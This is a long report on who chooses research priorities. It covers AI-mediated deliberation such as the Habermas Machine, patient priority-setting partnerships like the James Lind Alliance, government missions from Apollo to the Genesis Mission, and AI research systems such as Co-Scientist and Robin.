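AI might help large numbers of people deliberate, or it might simulate them. The best-known attempt to help is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In their experiments, up to five people each wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to run a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. The participants ranked these and criticised the winner, which the system then revised. Each question took about 15 minutes.

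*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes the AI mediator's developers, reports that groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group.

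*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out, however, that the machine's voting rule can let a slight majority override everyone else. This matters for medical research because people with a rare disease will almost always be outnumbered.

Going from five people to all of humanity is also a big step. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground within each group, and then combining the groups' statements ten at a time. They say this needs testing, and warn that statements written to please large groups could become bland. Almost everyone could endorse "research should improve people's lives", but that would not help a funder choose between malaria and dementia.

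The machine also lacked the part of Kitcher's procedure in which people learn about the science. Its developers designed it to combine opinions, not to check whether those opinions were well informed. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could brief participants too, but recognise that it might lead them to predetermined conclusions. If AI briefed the participants, estimated the chances of success and drafted the agendas, it could have great influence even if people cast every vote.

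People may not want AI involved in deliberation at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it. The study did not test their reactions to actual AI output, so they might change their minds after trying it.

Simulating people has worked less well so far. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user and then deliberates on the user's behalf. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649, where 1 is the maximum. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is rough. But in one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Agents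 with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own tendencies were replacing the agents' information about their users. If so, a simulation with a million agents could produce much the same opinion a million times, which would defeat the purpose of including every viewpoint.

A better simulation would still be hard to check. We can compare an AI's election forecast with the result, but nobody has ever assembled Kitcher's ideal group. Larroulet Philippi's objection applies to AI as well, because we would have no direct way to find out whether its prediction of the group's choice was right.

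None of these experiments set out to test whether AI could help people choose research priorities. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes the closest example, the Recursive Public project. Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's, and AI helped summarise the results. They produced a list of priorities for AI policy, then discussed one of them in depth. To choose research questions, participants would also have to consider which ones science could answer.

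### Helping people deliberate or replacing them

Heidari and Mohseni rely on Kitcher when they reject replacing deliberation with an AI's predictions, but his 2001 standard concerns only the result. If an AI could reliably predict what the ideal group would choose, a government could meet the standard by following its advice, without anyone deliberating. To explain why people should still take part, Heidari and Mohseni need to appeal to the value of self-government, which is the point of their election analogy. Keren's objection supports this appeal, because people can't govern themselves through an imaginary vote.

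An AI mediator is compatible with self-government if people supply the opinions, can correct the summary and make the final choice. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* adds that, as well as approving a statement, participants need to be able to trace how the system used their contributions and challenge any misrepresentation.

Habermolt's agents go further towards replacing people, because they can join a discussion without their users knowing. Users can correct or withdraw what their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them an action that may have misrepresented them. But a user who never reads the email is letting the agent deliberate for them as well as write for them.

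Simulation could still help before a real meeting. A funder planning a panel on dementia research could ask an AI which viewpoints were missing, perhaps those of people who care for a parent while working nights, and then invite some of those people.

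## What happens when patients and the public choose research questions?

Kitcher's ideal group is imaginary, but patients, carers and members of the public have helped choose real research questions for about twenty years. For example, the James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative that began in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together in priority-setting partnerships. Each partnership covers one condition or area of care and produces a ranked list of ten research questions. The first, on asthma, finished in 2007, and more than 150 had published lists by 2024, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*.

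### From an open survey to a top ten

The James Lind Alliance (2021) sets out the method in a guidebook. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians runs each partnership, with an independent adviser as chair, and the work usually takes 12 to 18 months:

1. *Open survey.* The group asks patients, carers and clinicians which questions they want research to answer.
2. *Sorting.* An information specialist removes submissions that are out of scope and merges similar ones into summary questions. The steering group checks the wording.
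3. *Evidence check.* The specialist searches existing research, mainly systematic reviews, which combine the results of comparable studies. Questions that already have an answer come off the list.
4. *Interim ranking.* A second survey asks people to pick the questions that matter most to them. The partnership scores clinicians separately from patients and carers, so that the larger group can't outvote the smaller one.
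5. *Final workshop.* Between 12 and 30 people discuss a shortlist of about 25 questions. They rank the questions in small groups, combine the results, change groups and rank them again, then agree on a top ten together.

Drug companies can't vote, and neither can researchers unless they are also clinicians, patients or carers. The Alliance reasons that companies and researchers already have other ways to influence what gets studied.

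Giving each group equal weight can still exclude a question that one group cares about deeply. Suppose there are 100 questions, and each group gives 100 points to its favourite, 99 to the next, and so on down to 1. A question that patients rank first and clinicians rank last scores 101, so it loses to a question that both groups rank 49th, which scores 104. In the type 2 diabetes partnership, patients and clinicians disagreed so much that the partnership took each group's favourites to the workshop instead of combining their rankings. It also added a question that had ranked highly among Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents.

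### Children's cancer: from 1,299 questions to ten

*Research priorities for children's cancer* (Aldiss, Hollis and colleagues, 2023) describes a partnership that two British charities set up with the Alliance in 2019. In the first survey, 488 people submitted 1,299 questions. Parents, other relatives and friends made up 60% of respondents, professionals 30%, and patients and survivors only 10%. The team removed 139 questions as out of scope and condensed the rest into 108. Four of these already had answers and researchers were working on three more, which left 101.

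In the second survey, 327 people each chose up to 15 questions. The steering group took the ten most popular questions from each of three groups: patients and survivors, families and friends, and professionals. Some questions appeared on more than one list, so the shortlist had 21.

Children took part separately. Seventy-one young patients, survivors and siblings sent in questions, and eight of them, aged 8 to 16, met to choose a top five. Their top priority was improving the experience of being in hospital, through better food, internet and toys, and open visiting. Two of their five questions were new, which brought the total for the final workshop to 23.

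Four young adults who had cancer as children, six relatives and 15 professionals attended the workshop. Their first priority was to find treatments that are more effective, are easier to tolerate and have fewer side effects. Their second was to find out why children develop cancer and whether it could be prevented. They ranked the children's first choice sixth.

Most participants arrived favouring questions from their own experience or work, but the discussion led them to prefer ones that could help as many families as possible. They decided that a question about Hickman lines, the tubes through which staff give drugs and take blood, was too specific. But they voted to move a question about a less common concern, chronic fatigue and pain after treatment, from eleventh place to tenth after two young adults explained how much these problems affected their lives.

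### Do patients want different research?

The Alliance was partly a response to a study of osteoarthritis of the knee. Tallon and colleagues (2000), in *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, reviewed published and unpublished research on treatments, then used focus groups and a postal survey to ask users of such research what they wanted. Drugs accounted for 59% of the studies and surgery for 26%. Of the 67 survey respondents, 24 ranked knee replacement as the top priority and 14 chose education and advice.

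People wanted more research on surgery. Many surgical studies already existed, but few were randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance and so give the most reliable comparisons. According to Buckley (2008), 83% of the published randomised trials that Tallon and colleagues found were of drugs and only 3% were of surgery.

In *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*, Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) made a broader comparison by counting the treatments mentioned in the priorities of the first 14 partnerships and in random samples of trials that recruited patients in Britain and were registered between 2003 and 2012. The table shows their corrected figures.

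| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological medicines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Psychological and physical therapies, education, services, diet and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Companies naturally test the drugs they hope to sell, but even in non-commercial trials, drugs had twice the share that they had in the partnerships' lists. Crowe and colleagues suggest that a drug is easier to test than a psychological therapy or a new way of running a clinic, and that some of the patients' questions never occur to researchers. After the asthma partnership drew attention to breathing exercises, for example, a funder paid for a trial of them.

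However, the gap may be smaller than it looks. Crowe and colleagues put a priority under "other" if it named no particular treatment. That included the question of which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, even though the answer could be a drug. The comparison would also miss studies other than trials, which some of the patients' questions may need.

Research on kidney disease shows a similar gap. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* found that only about 20% of clinical research addressed the ten questions that mattered most to people on or near dialysis and their carers. These comparisons show that patients want different research from what is being done, but not whether that research would do more good.

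### How many of the questions get funded?

*Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, a dissertation by Tatum, examined 525 questions from partnerships' lists and found that 17% had led to funded research. Counting other follow-up, such as a funder's brief inviting proposals, raised the figure to 45%. The 17% includes studies still under way, so the share of questions answered is presumably lower. Questions near the top of a list did better, as did those that specified the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. Funders might have supported some of this research without the lists.

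Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance...*, checked whether research was addressing the 23 questions from the children's cancer workshop. They examined 452 studies that 30 funders had supported with nearly £113 million between January 2020 and July 2025. Of these, 365 studies, worth £94.2 million, aimed at least partly at more effective and kinder treatments. Five of the 23 questions received no funding, including the children's first choice, how to improve the experience of being in hospital.

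This doesn't prove that funders ignored the list, since about half of the period came before the final workshop. Some funders may also have thought hospitals could provide better food and internet without waiting for research.

But funders could match the patients' first priority without changing what they did, because almost any research on cancer drugs could count as a search for better treatments. About 85% of the studies that counted towards it were pre-clinical, such as laboratory work on how tumours resist drugs. Workshop participants had chosen broad questions to help as many people as possible, and this left researchers and funders to make most of the detailed choices.

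Funders have begun to act on partnerships' priorities. Bish and colleagues welcome a recent, continuing call from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research for studies based on them. A call like this gives researchers a reason to read the priority lists, which they otherwise have little incentive to do.

### Twelve thousand questions from the Dutch public

In 2015 the Netherlands invited everyone to suggest questions for science in any field. Citizens, scientists, businesses and other organisations sent in nearly 12,000. Gunning-Schepers recalls in *Inspiration* that far more people than expected submitted questions or came to the conferences, festivals and "living room lectures" held to discuss them.

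A coalition of universities, research funders and business groups merged the submissions into 140 large questions, an average of about 85 submissions per question. It then connected the questions through "routes", broad themes that cut across disciplines. The government adopted 16 routes as a starting point and left researchers and their institutions to develop them, according to the Dutch research council (NWO, 2016). The number of routes later rose to 25, according to Research Professional News' *The Dutch Research Agenda incorporates thousands of questions submitted by the public*.

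NWO took charge of the programme in 2018. By the end of 2021 it had distributed €200 million among 190 projects, but most of the 140 questions had received no attention, according to the consultancy Technopolis Group. The education and science ministry had set aside about €90 million a year, and researchers complained that this was far too little for so many questions. The annual budget later rose to €130 million.

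Funding mostly went to research under the routes rather than to individual questions. Research consortia applied for grants under the routes, and government departments also issued calls on their own themes. After an evaluation in 2022, NWO narrowed its main competition further, and *NWA ORC 2024* (2024) invited proposals only on themes that the routes had put forward, each based on at least one of the 140 questions. The public therefore had a large part in suggesting questions but a much smaller one in deciding which to fund. Patients in a British partnership choose the final ten questions but have no budget to fund them.

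### Whose choices are they?

The people in a partnership may not represent everyone else affected. Most respondents to the children's cancer surveys were white, and males were under-represented. No family doctors or other primary care staff answered the first survey, although they are often the first to see a child with symptoms. Professionals outnumbered patients and relatives by 15 to 10 at the final workshop.

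The Alliance replies that balancing clinical and patient viewpoints matters more than whether each participant is representative. That is a fair aim for a meeting of 25 people, but it doesn't help families who never heard about the survey. Partnerships can reach more of these families. The children's cancer team, for example, used separate surveys for three age groups and animations that parents could use to explain the project.

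How organisers run a workshop can also affect its result. In an interview study, *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020) concluded that uncertainties about the process may influence the top ten, and urged partnerships to report them. At the children's cancer workshop, participants moved questions up after hearing that children had chosen them. This was probably a good reason to move them, but it shows that the information organisers provide can affect the ranking.

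The Alliance accepts that different people on a different day could produce a different list. It uses neutral facilitators and structured ranking to stop anyone from dominating. In the children's cancer workshop, all three small groups put the same question first after their initial discussion, which suggests that the top choice didn't depend on how participants were grouped. Running two separate workshops on the same shortlist would better test whether the other nine choices depend on who takes part.

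When experts turn a person's worry into a research question, they can change its meaning. The children's cancer team excluded "Why does paediatric cancer research receive so very little funding?" because they thought research couldn't answer it, though an economist or political scientist might disagree. The team planned to discuss such questions in a separate article. Parents and a survivor on the steering group helped check the wording of the remaining questions, and the Alliance requires a record linking the final list to the original submissions.

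Partnerships may also neglect basic science. Participants in the children's cancer partnership preferred questions about what to do over questions that only described a problem, and people asked about their own illness are unlikely to propose basic research on, for example, fruit flies. The participants did rank the causes of cancer second and the causes of relapse fifth, and both need laboratory research. But a partnership on one disease is poorly placed to judge research that might mainly benefit another field. This is a good reason not to let partnerships direct a whole research budget, although it doesn't justify ignoring them on the conditions they know.

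### Can AI sort the questions or replace the participants?

Sorting the submissions and checking them against existing evidence takes an information specialist about 20 to 30 days, so it is an obvious job for AI. AI could also look for questions in what patients have already written. *Patient-Centered Research Through Artificial Intelligence to Identify Priorities in Cancer Care* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used AI to propose research topics from 614,464 messages that 25,549 people with breast or skin cancer had sent through patient portals. Six experienced clinicians judged a third of the topics both highly meaningful and novel.

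This method could include people who would never answer a survey about research. But patients usually write to a clinic because they need something from it, and that may not be what they most want scientists to study. Clinicians rated the topics, so the study doesn't show whether patients would have chosen them.

Other researchers asked ChatGPT for a complete list of research priorities for pandemic preparedness and compared it with an expert panel's list. They found "striking similarities and interesting differences", according to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*. Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2025), in *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises*, add that ChatGPT's priorities were broader than those of the experts, whose exercise had taken months.

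The choice of AI tool can also affect which research priorities are suggested. In *Exploring variation in research priorities generated by AI tools*, Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2026) asked five tools for research priorities to improve the treatment of cancer, COVID-19, HIV and Alzheimer's. Gemini's answers were very similar to those of the other tools, while DeepSeek's and Perplexity's differed most.

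An AI's agreement with experts is weak evidence that it could stand in for patients. Language models learn from text that contains plenty of expert opinion, and Crowe and colleagues' comparison suggests that patients often have different priorities. A better test would be to give an AI only material from before a partnership began and see whether it could predict the final list, including choices such as better hospital food.

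Even an accurate prediction would leave out the discussion. Garry and colleagues warn that people who had no part in making a list may feel alienated by it and be less willing to act on it. One use they suggest is adding AI's questions to the long list before the survey. This avoids much of the problem because people still decide whether any of those questions deserve a place in the top ten.

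## What happens when governments set the goals of science?

Patients and the public can draw up lists of research questions, but governments control much of the money needed to answer them. Some governments choose a goal themselves, such as a Moon landing or a cure for cancer, and pay scientists and companies to reach it. Economists call this mission-oriented policy.

### Planned science or a republic of science?

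In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal argued for planning scientific research. He thought capitalism wasted science on weapons and private profit, and he admired the Soviet Union for directing research towards people's needs. He wanted scientists to help write the plans and to revise them as discoveries came in.

Michael Polanyi wanted scientists to judge research by their own standards of merit, and he helped found the Society for Freedom in Science to oppose central planning of research. In *The Republic of Science* he compared research to a jigsaw puzzle. He argued that a large group would finish the puzzle fastest by working in sight of one another, so that each person could respond whenever someone else fitted a piece. If they all waited for orders from one director, they would go little faster than the director could alone.

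Polanyi also thought nobody could foresee what research would be useful for. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio about possible technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of any. Months later there was one, the atomic bomb. But the bomb is an awkward example for Polanyi because it came from a government project with a single goal.

Soviet biology is an awkward example for Bernal. In 1948 the Soviet authorities suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected it, and Bernal defended Lysenko. But the worst damage came from telling biologists how heredity works, which a government doesn't have to do when it asks them for better wheat.

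Americans had a similar argument about government science after the Second World War. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia wanted a national science foundation that would direct research towards social and economic needs, spread money across the states and keep patents in public hands. People representing the interests of ordinary citizens, including workers and consumers, would help run it. Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, wanted scientists to control the foundation and fund the best basic research.

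President Truman vetoed a bill close to Bush's plan in 1947 because it would have given control of public money to people who did not answer to the president. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950. It funded basic research, as Bush wanted, but the president appointed its director, and its budget for 1952 was only $3.5 million. By then the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health were already paying for most federal research, each for its own purposes, so Bush's model never applied to more than part of American science.

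### What makes a goal a mission?

The economist Mariana Mazzucato is the best-known defender of missions today. In a 2018 report for the European Commission, she wrote that a mission should matter to the public and have a measurable target with a deadline. It should also involve several disciplines and industries, and leave room for many competing solutions. One of her examples was reducing the burden of dementia. A government following her advice would set a target and a deadline, then fund work on drugs, care and prevention without deciding beforehand which would succeed.

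This partly answers Polanyi, because the government chooses the goal and lets others decide how to reach it. But it still has to choose an achievable goal.

In April 1961, eight days after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy asked Vice-President Johnson to find a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". A small group of officials and engineers settled on a crewed Moon landing, and Congress paid for the Apollo programme to achieve it. Most polls in the 1960s found that Americans did not think it was worth the money. NASA compared three competing ways of getting there before choosing one that used a small separate landing craft, which many of its engineers had at first dismissed. Astronauts landed in July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline, and NASA later put the cost at $25.4 billion.

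The public had a larger part in the **war on cancer**. The philanthropist Mary Lasker and her allies lobbied for it, bought newspaper advertisements and helped prompt a flood of letters to Congress. A 1970 congressional resolution called for the conquest of cancer by 1976, in time for the country's 200th birthday. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and the National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled by 1977. Some scientists objected that nobody yet understood the disease well enough for a crash programme.

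They were right about the deadline. The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. A good part of the fall came from people smoking less, and earlier detection and better treatment also contributed. The research helped, but it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the war on cancer.

In 2021 the European Union launched five missions, on cancer, climate adaptation, oceans and waters, soil, and climate-neutral cities. EU institutions chose the broad areas, and boards of experts proposed the goals after meetings with citizens. The cities mission aims for 100 climate-neutral cities by 2030, and 377 cities applied to join. In *EU Missions Two Years On* (2023), the European Commission reported progress but called for stronger political leadership and more money from outside the research budget. Cities need money and people to install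 heat pumps, for example, as well as research to improve them.

### Why the Moon was easier than the slums

The economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a country that could land people on the Moon could not fix the problems of its inner cities. He thought the common answer, that politicians did not care enough, was only part of the explanation. Engineers understood the physics of a Moon landing, could test each part on the ground and would know when they had succeeded. Nobody knew as much about how to teach poor children well, and a method that worked in one school might fail in the next. People also disagreed about what a good education was, and many reforms would have made somebody worse off.

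Cancer was somewhere in between. Almost everybody wanted a cure, but no one knew how to find it. More money could pay for more attempts and for the basic biology that scientists turned out to need, but it could not ensure a cure by 1976.

Economists have found mixed evidence on whether government-directed research helps the economy. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) found that places where Bush's wartime office funded more research went on to produce more patents in the same technologies until at least the 1970s, and gained more high-technology businesses and jobs. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley found that NASA's spending during the space race also increased manufacturing in related industries, but by about as much as other kinds of government spending would have. Both studies measure economic effects, so they can't show whether radar or a Moon landing was worth having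 for its own sake.

Changing what scientists work on is also expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers found that the National Institutes of Health had to offer a lot of grant money on specified topics to move researchers even a short way from their usual work. But the scientists who applied were productive enough that the extra cost may have been worth it.

### The Genesis Mission

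The Genesis Mission is the clearest case so far of a government setting goals for science done with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, leads the work. The mission's goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The department is building a shared platform of data, supercomputers and AI models, including AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

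Under the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), officials choose the goals. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The president's science adviser would then review the list and expand it with other agencies. They are to update it every year to match, among other things, the administration's research priorities.

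The Department of Energy published 26 challenges in its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* in February 2026. The table lists five of them.

| Challenge | What DOE wants | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Design, license, build and run reactors faster and more cheaply | At least twice as fast, with operating costs cut by more than 50% |
| Nuclear clean-up | Treat about 90 million gallons of radioactive waste | A "significant" reduction in a $540 billion liability |
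| Fusion | Get fusion power onto the grid sooner | No figure or date |
| Buildings | Make homes and offices cheaper to build and run | No figure or date |
| Quantum algorithms | Find algorithms with a provable advantage over ordinary computing | No figure or date |

Eleven of the 26 challenge titles concern nuclear energy, materials, waste or weapons, and none names a disease. This reflects who wrote the list. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, reports that most of the challenges came from projects already under way at the national laboratories. Other agencies joined in July 2026 and added childhood cancer, the causes of chronic disease, veterans' health and faster design of weapons components, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). More than 15 agencies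 now take part.

The abilities of AI also influenced the choice. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the mission, said a suitable problem probably has "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model gets better at it as the model and its training data grow. This is a sensible way to decide where to use AI but a poor way to decide what a country most needs to know, because an important problem may have very little data.

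By late 2026 the mission had mostly chosen teams and begun building tools. DOE announced $320 million for the platform and scientific AI models in December 2025. In July 2026 it selected 278 projects, according to its release *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. In October DOE announced 12 larger awards totaling $159 million in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One team will build a computer replica of a fusion device, and another will try to speed up calculations in particle physics. It is too early to say whether the mission will meet any of its main goals.

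### Did the public have a say?

The public had very little direct say. The order did not require officials to consult anyone outside government about the list. The Department of Energy (DOE) invited more than 400 people from universities and research charities to a summit on 18 February, six days after it had published the challenges. Its *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) shows that the organisers asked which challenges most needed workshops and what resources the teams would need. Participants wanted DOE to group the 26 challenges into themes, and many thought making AI's discoveries trustworthy mattered more than making them quickly. DOE staff used AI to help summarise the discussions.

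Americans elected the president, and Congress can refuse to fund the work. But according to IFP, most of the early money came from DOE's regular budget, so Congress did not have to approve the 26 challenges before work began. Congress voted separately to fund some AI research, including $150 million for civilian science. Gil wants Congress to provide more money and pass a law making the mission permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Debating that law would give elected representatives a better chance to change the goals.

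Independent scientists lost one way of influencing DOE's research agenda when the department merged six advisory committees, each covering a different field, into one. *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster asked at a June 2026 hearing how the department could now decide between two approaches to fusion. Energy Secretary Chris Wright replied that it was hearing from more scientists than before, inside and outside government. "You have no process that I perceive," Foster said. Advice from many people is useful, but without a formal process outsiders can't easily tell whose advice influenced a decision.

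The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, defends government goal-setting more broadly. In *Science*, a report he presents as a successor to Bush's, Kratsios (2026) writes that the government should "set clear scientific goals" and that it hasn't worked to fund basic research and trust technological strength to follow. He also wants to give individual scientists more freedom and longer grants, which Bush would have liked. Kilgore might have liked the call for government goals, but he wanted workers and consumers to help run the system, while the people Kratsios mentions consulting are entrepreneurs, researchers and venture capitalists.

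The Genesis Mission therefore meets the basic requirement of the authority argument, because people who answer to voters chose its goals. Like Apollo, it falls well short of Heidari and Mohseni's hope that the communities affected by research would help set its priorities. But AI could make the choice of goals more important than it was for Apollo, because a government that can get research done faster can also pursue a bad goal faster.

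### Goals that are easy to measure

IFP wants DOE to pick a handful of challenges and set a measurable result for each, pointing out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26. Measurable results would make failure harder to hide. Apollo had such a goal, since everyone could see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home, but meeting it did not show that the Moon had been the best use of $25.4 billion.

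People disagreed even about whether cancer outcomes were improving. Suppose a man will die of a tumour in 2000 whatever doctors do. He survives three years after diagnosis if they find it in 1997, but seven if a new test finds it in 1993. The earlier diagnosis makes him a success in the five-year survival statistics, although he lives no longer. In 1986, Bailar and Smith argued in *Progress Against Cancer?* that the death rate was the better measure, and that by this measure the United States was losing the fight against cancer. In 1987 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that survival had improved for most common cancers, but often by less than the published figures suggested.

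Governments can also loosen a target. The expert board for the EU's cancer mission proposed saving more than three million lives by 2030. The mission now aims to improve the lives of more than three million people, which would be much easier to claim.

The Genesis Mission's main goal, doubling research productivity, has the same weakness. When asked at the June hearing how he would measure it, Wright suggested the speed of drug discovery, or getting $2 trillion worth of research for $1 trillion. Drug discovery is only one field, and the second measure requires somebody to put a price on discoveries. A laboratory that produced twice as many papers could claim to have met that measure without finding anything more useful.

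The nuclear target, to halve the cost of running a plant, is clearer. But meeting it might not make electricity from new plants cheap, because construction is usually their largest cost.

Some research has no obvious target. IFP advises DOE to keep funding scientists' own ideas, because the department's small early investments contributed to advances such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR and AlphaFold. But a mission competes with that research for money. Foster called Genesis a "tax" on DOE's other science, which Wright denied, and in November Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The administration's budget request would cut DOE's biological and environmental research by 54%. Wright defended the cut, saying it would move money to "where it will make the most impact", such as using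 AI to track hurricanes better.

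## What do people still decide when they use an AI research system?

After a government names a goal, somebody must turn it into questions, hypotheses and experiments. AI research systems can now do part of that work. US national laboratories have had early access to one such system, Google's Co-Scientist, through the Genesis Mission, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026). These systems differ in how much they leave to their users. Co-Scientist needs a research goal, while others need only the name of a disease, a dataset, or a sentence describing the kind of topic to look for.

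### From a goal to a ranked list

Co-Scientist, which its developers described in *Nature* in May 2026, proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. It consists of several agents built on Google's Gemini language models, and it works in six steps:

1. *Goal.* A scientist writes down what the research should achieve, along with any preferences and constraints. A liver specialist might ask for treatments for scarring and rule out drugs that no regulator has approved.
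2. *Criteria.* The system adds default criteria to the scientist's own. Hypotheses should be plausible, novel, testable and safe.
3. *Generation.* One agent proposes hypotheses based on the scientific literature, and another groups similar ones together so that the search covers a wide range of ideas.
4. *Criticism.* An agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, much as a journal's referee would.
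5. *Ranking.* An agent compares hypotheses two at a time, sometimes by simulating a debate between scientists, and picks a winner.
6. *Reworking.* An agent refines and combines the leading hypotheses, which then compete again. Another looks for patterns in the debates, feeds them back to the other agents, and writes a final proposal for the scientist.

None of the four default criteria concerns how important an answer would be. A hypothesis about baldness could meet all four as well as one about malaria, so whoever writes the goal has to judge its importance. Google also has some say in which goals are pursued, because it added software that flags unethical ones.

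### What the ratings measure

Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses with Elo ratings, a method that chess organisations use to rank players. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that one hypothesis will beat the other:

*chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))*

Suppose A has a rating of 1400 and B has 1200. The exponent is −200 ÷ 400, or −0.5, and 10 to the power of −0.5 is about 0.32. A's chance of winning is therefore 1 ÷ 1.32, or about 76%. After each comparison the winner takes points from the loser, and an upset moves more points than an expected result. If at most 32 points can change hands, A gains about 8 by winning and loses about 24 by losing.

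An Elo rating shows only how a hypothesis compares with the others in its tournament. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change the odds the formula gives for any match. The best of a hundred bad hypotheses will therefore have a high rating. Unlike in chess, where the players' moves decide the winner, in Co-Scientist a language model from the same family that wrote the hypotheses decides which hypothesis wins.

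Co-Scientist rated the hypotheses in its developers' evaluations itself, which limits what those evaluations can prove. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of its best hypotheses rose as it used more computing time. In another test, seven experts supplied 15 goals along with their own best guesses at the answers, and given enough time, Co-Scientist produced hypotheses that it rated higher than the experts' guesses. These results show that the system gets better at producing hypotheses it rates highly, which may or may not be the ones a good scientist would choose.

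For 11 of the 15 goals, the developers also asked experts to rate the outputs without knowing which AI system had produced them. The experts preferred Co-Scientist's hypotheses to those of other AI models and rated them higher for novelty and likely impact. This is better evidence because people judged the outputs, but 11 goals is a small sample, and nobody had yet tested the ideas.

### Who decided what to test in the laboratory?

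People chose which of Co-Scientist's suggestions to test in the laboratory. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, specialists reviewed the suggestions and picked drugs to try on cells. Some of the drugs worked on the cells, but that is far from showing that they would help a patient.

Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Peltz picked two drugs after reviewing the literature and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate. Five drugs are too few to show whether Co-Scientist is the better judge in general, and the result concerns only which hypothesis to test first.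 Peltz had already decided that liver fibrosis was worth treating and that an existing drug would be a good way to treat it.

José Penadés, the microbiologist who said he didn't know whether a machine could ask a very good question, gave Co-Scientist a problem his team had solved but not yet published. They had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Within two days, the system returned five possible explanations, with the team's at the top. It might have saved them years of work, but somebody had to notice the puzzle and describe it clearly before the system could solve it.

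Google has since extended Co-Scientist into other parts of research. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes connecting it to a semi-automated reactor, where it designed a way to make a layered material. It also wrote whole papers. AI now carries out more of the research, but that doesn't by itself change who sets the goal.

### Robin needs only the name of a disease

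Robin, a system from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, also appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. The user names a disease, and Robin proposes what might be going wrong in the body, how to test treatments on cells, and which drugs to try.

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave their AI system, Robin, a disease to study, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten possible mechanisms, and ranked experiments for studying them. It chose the approach of helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, then proposed and ranked 30 existing drugs.

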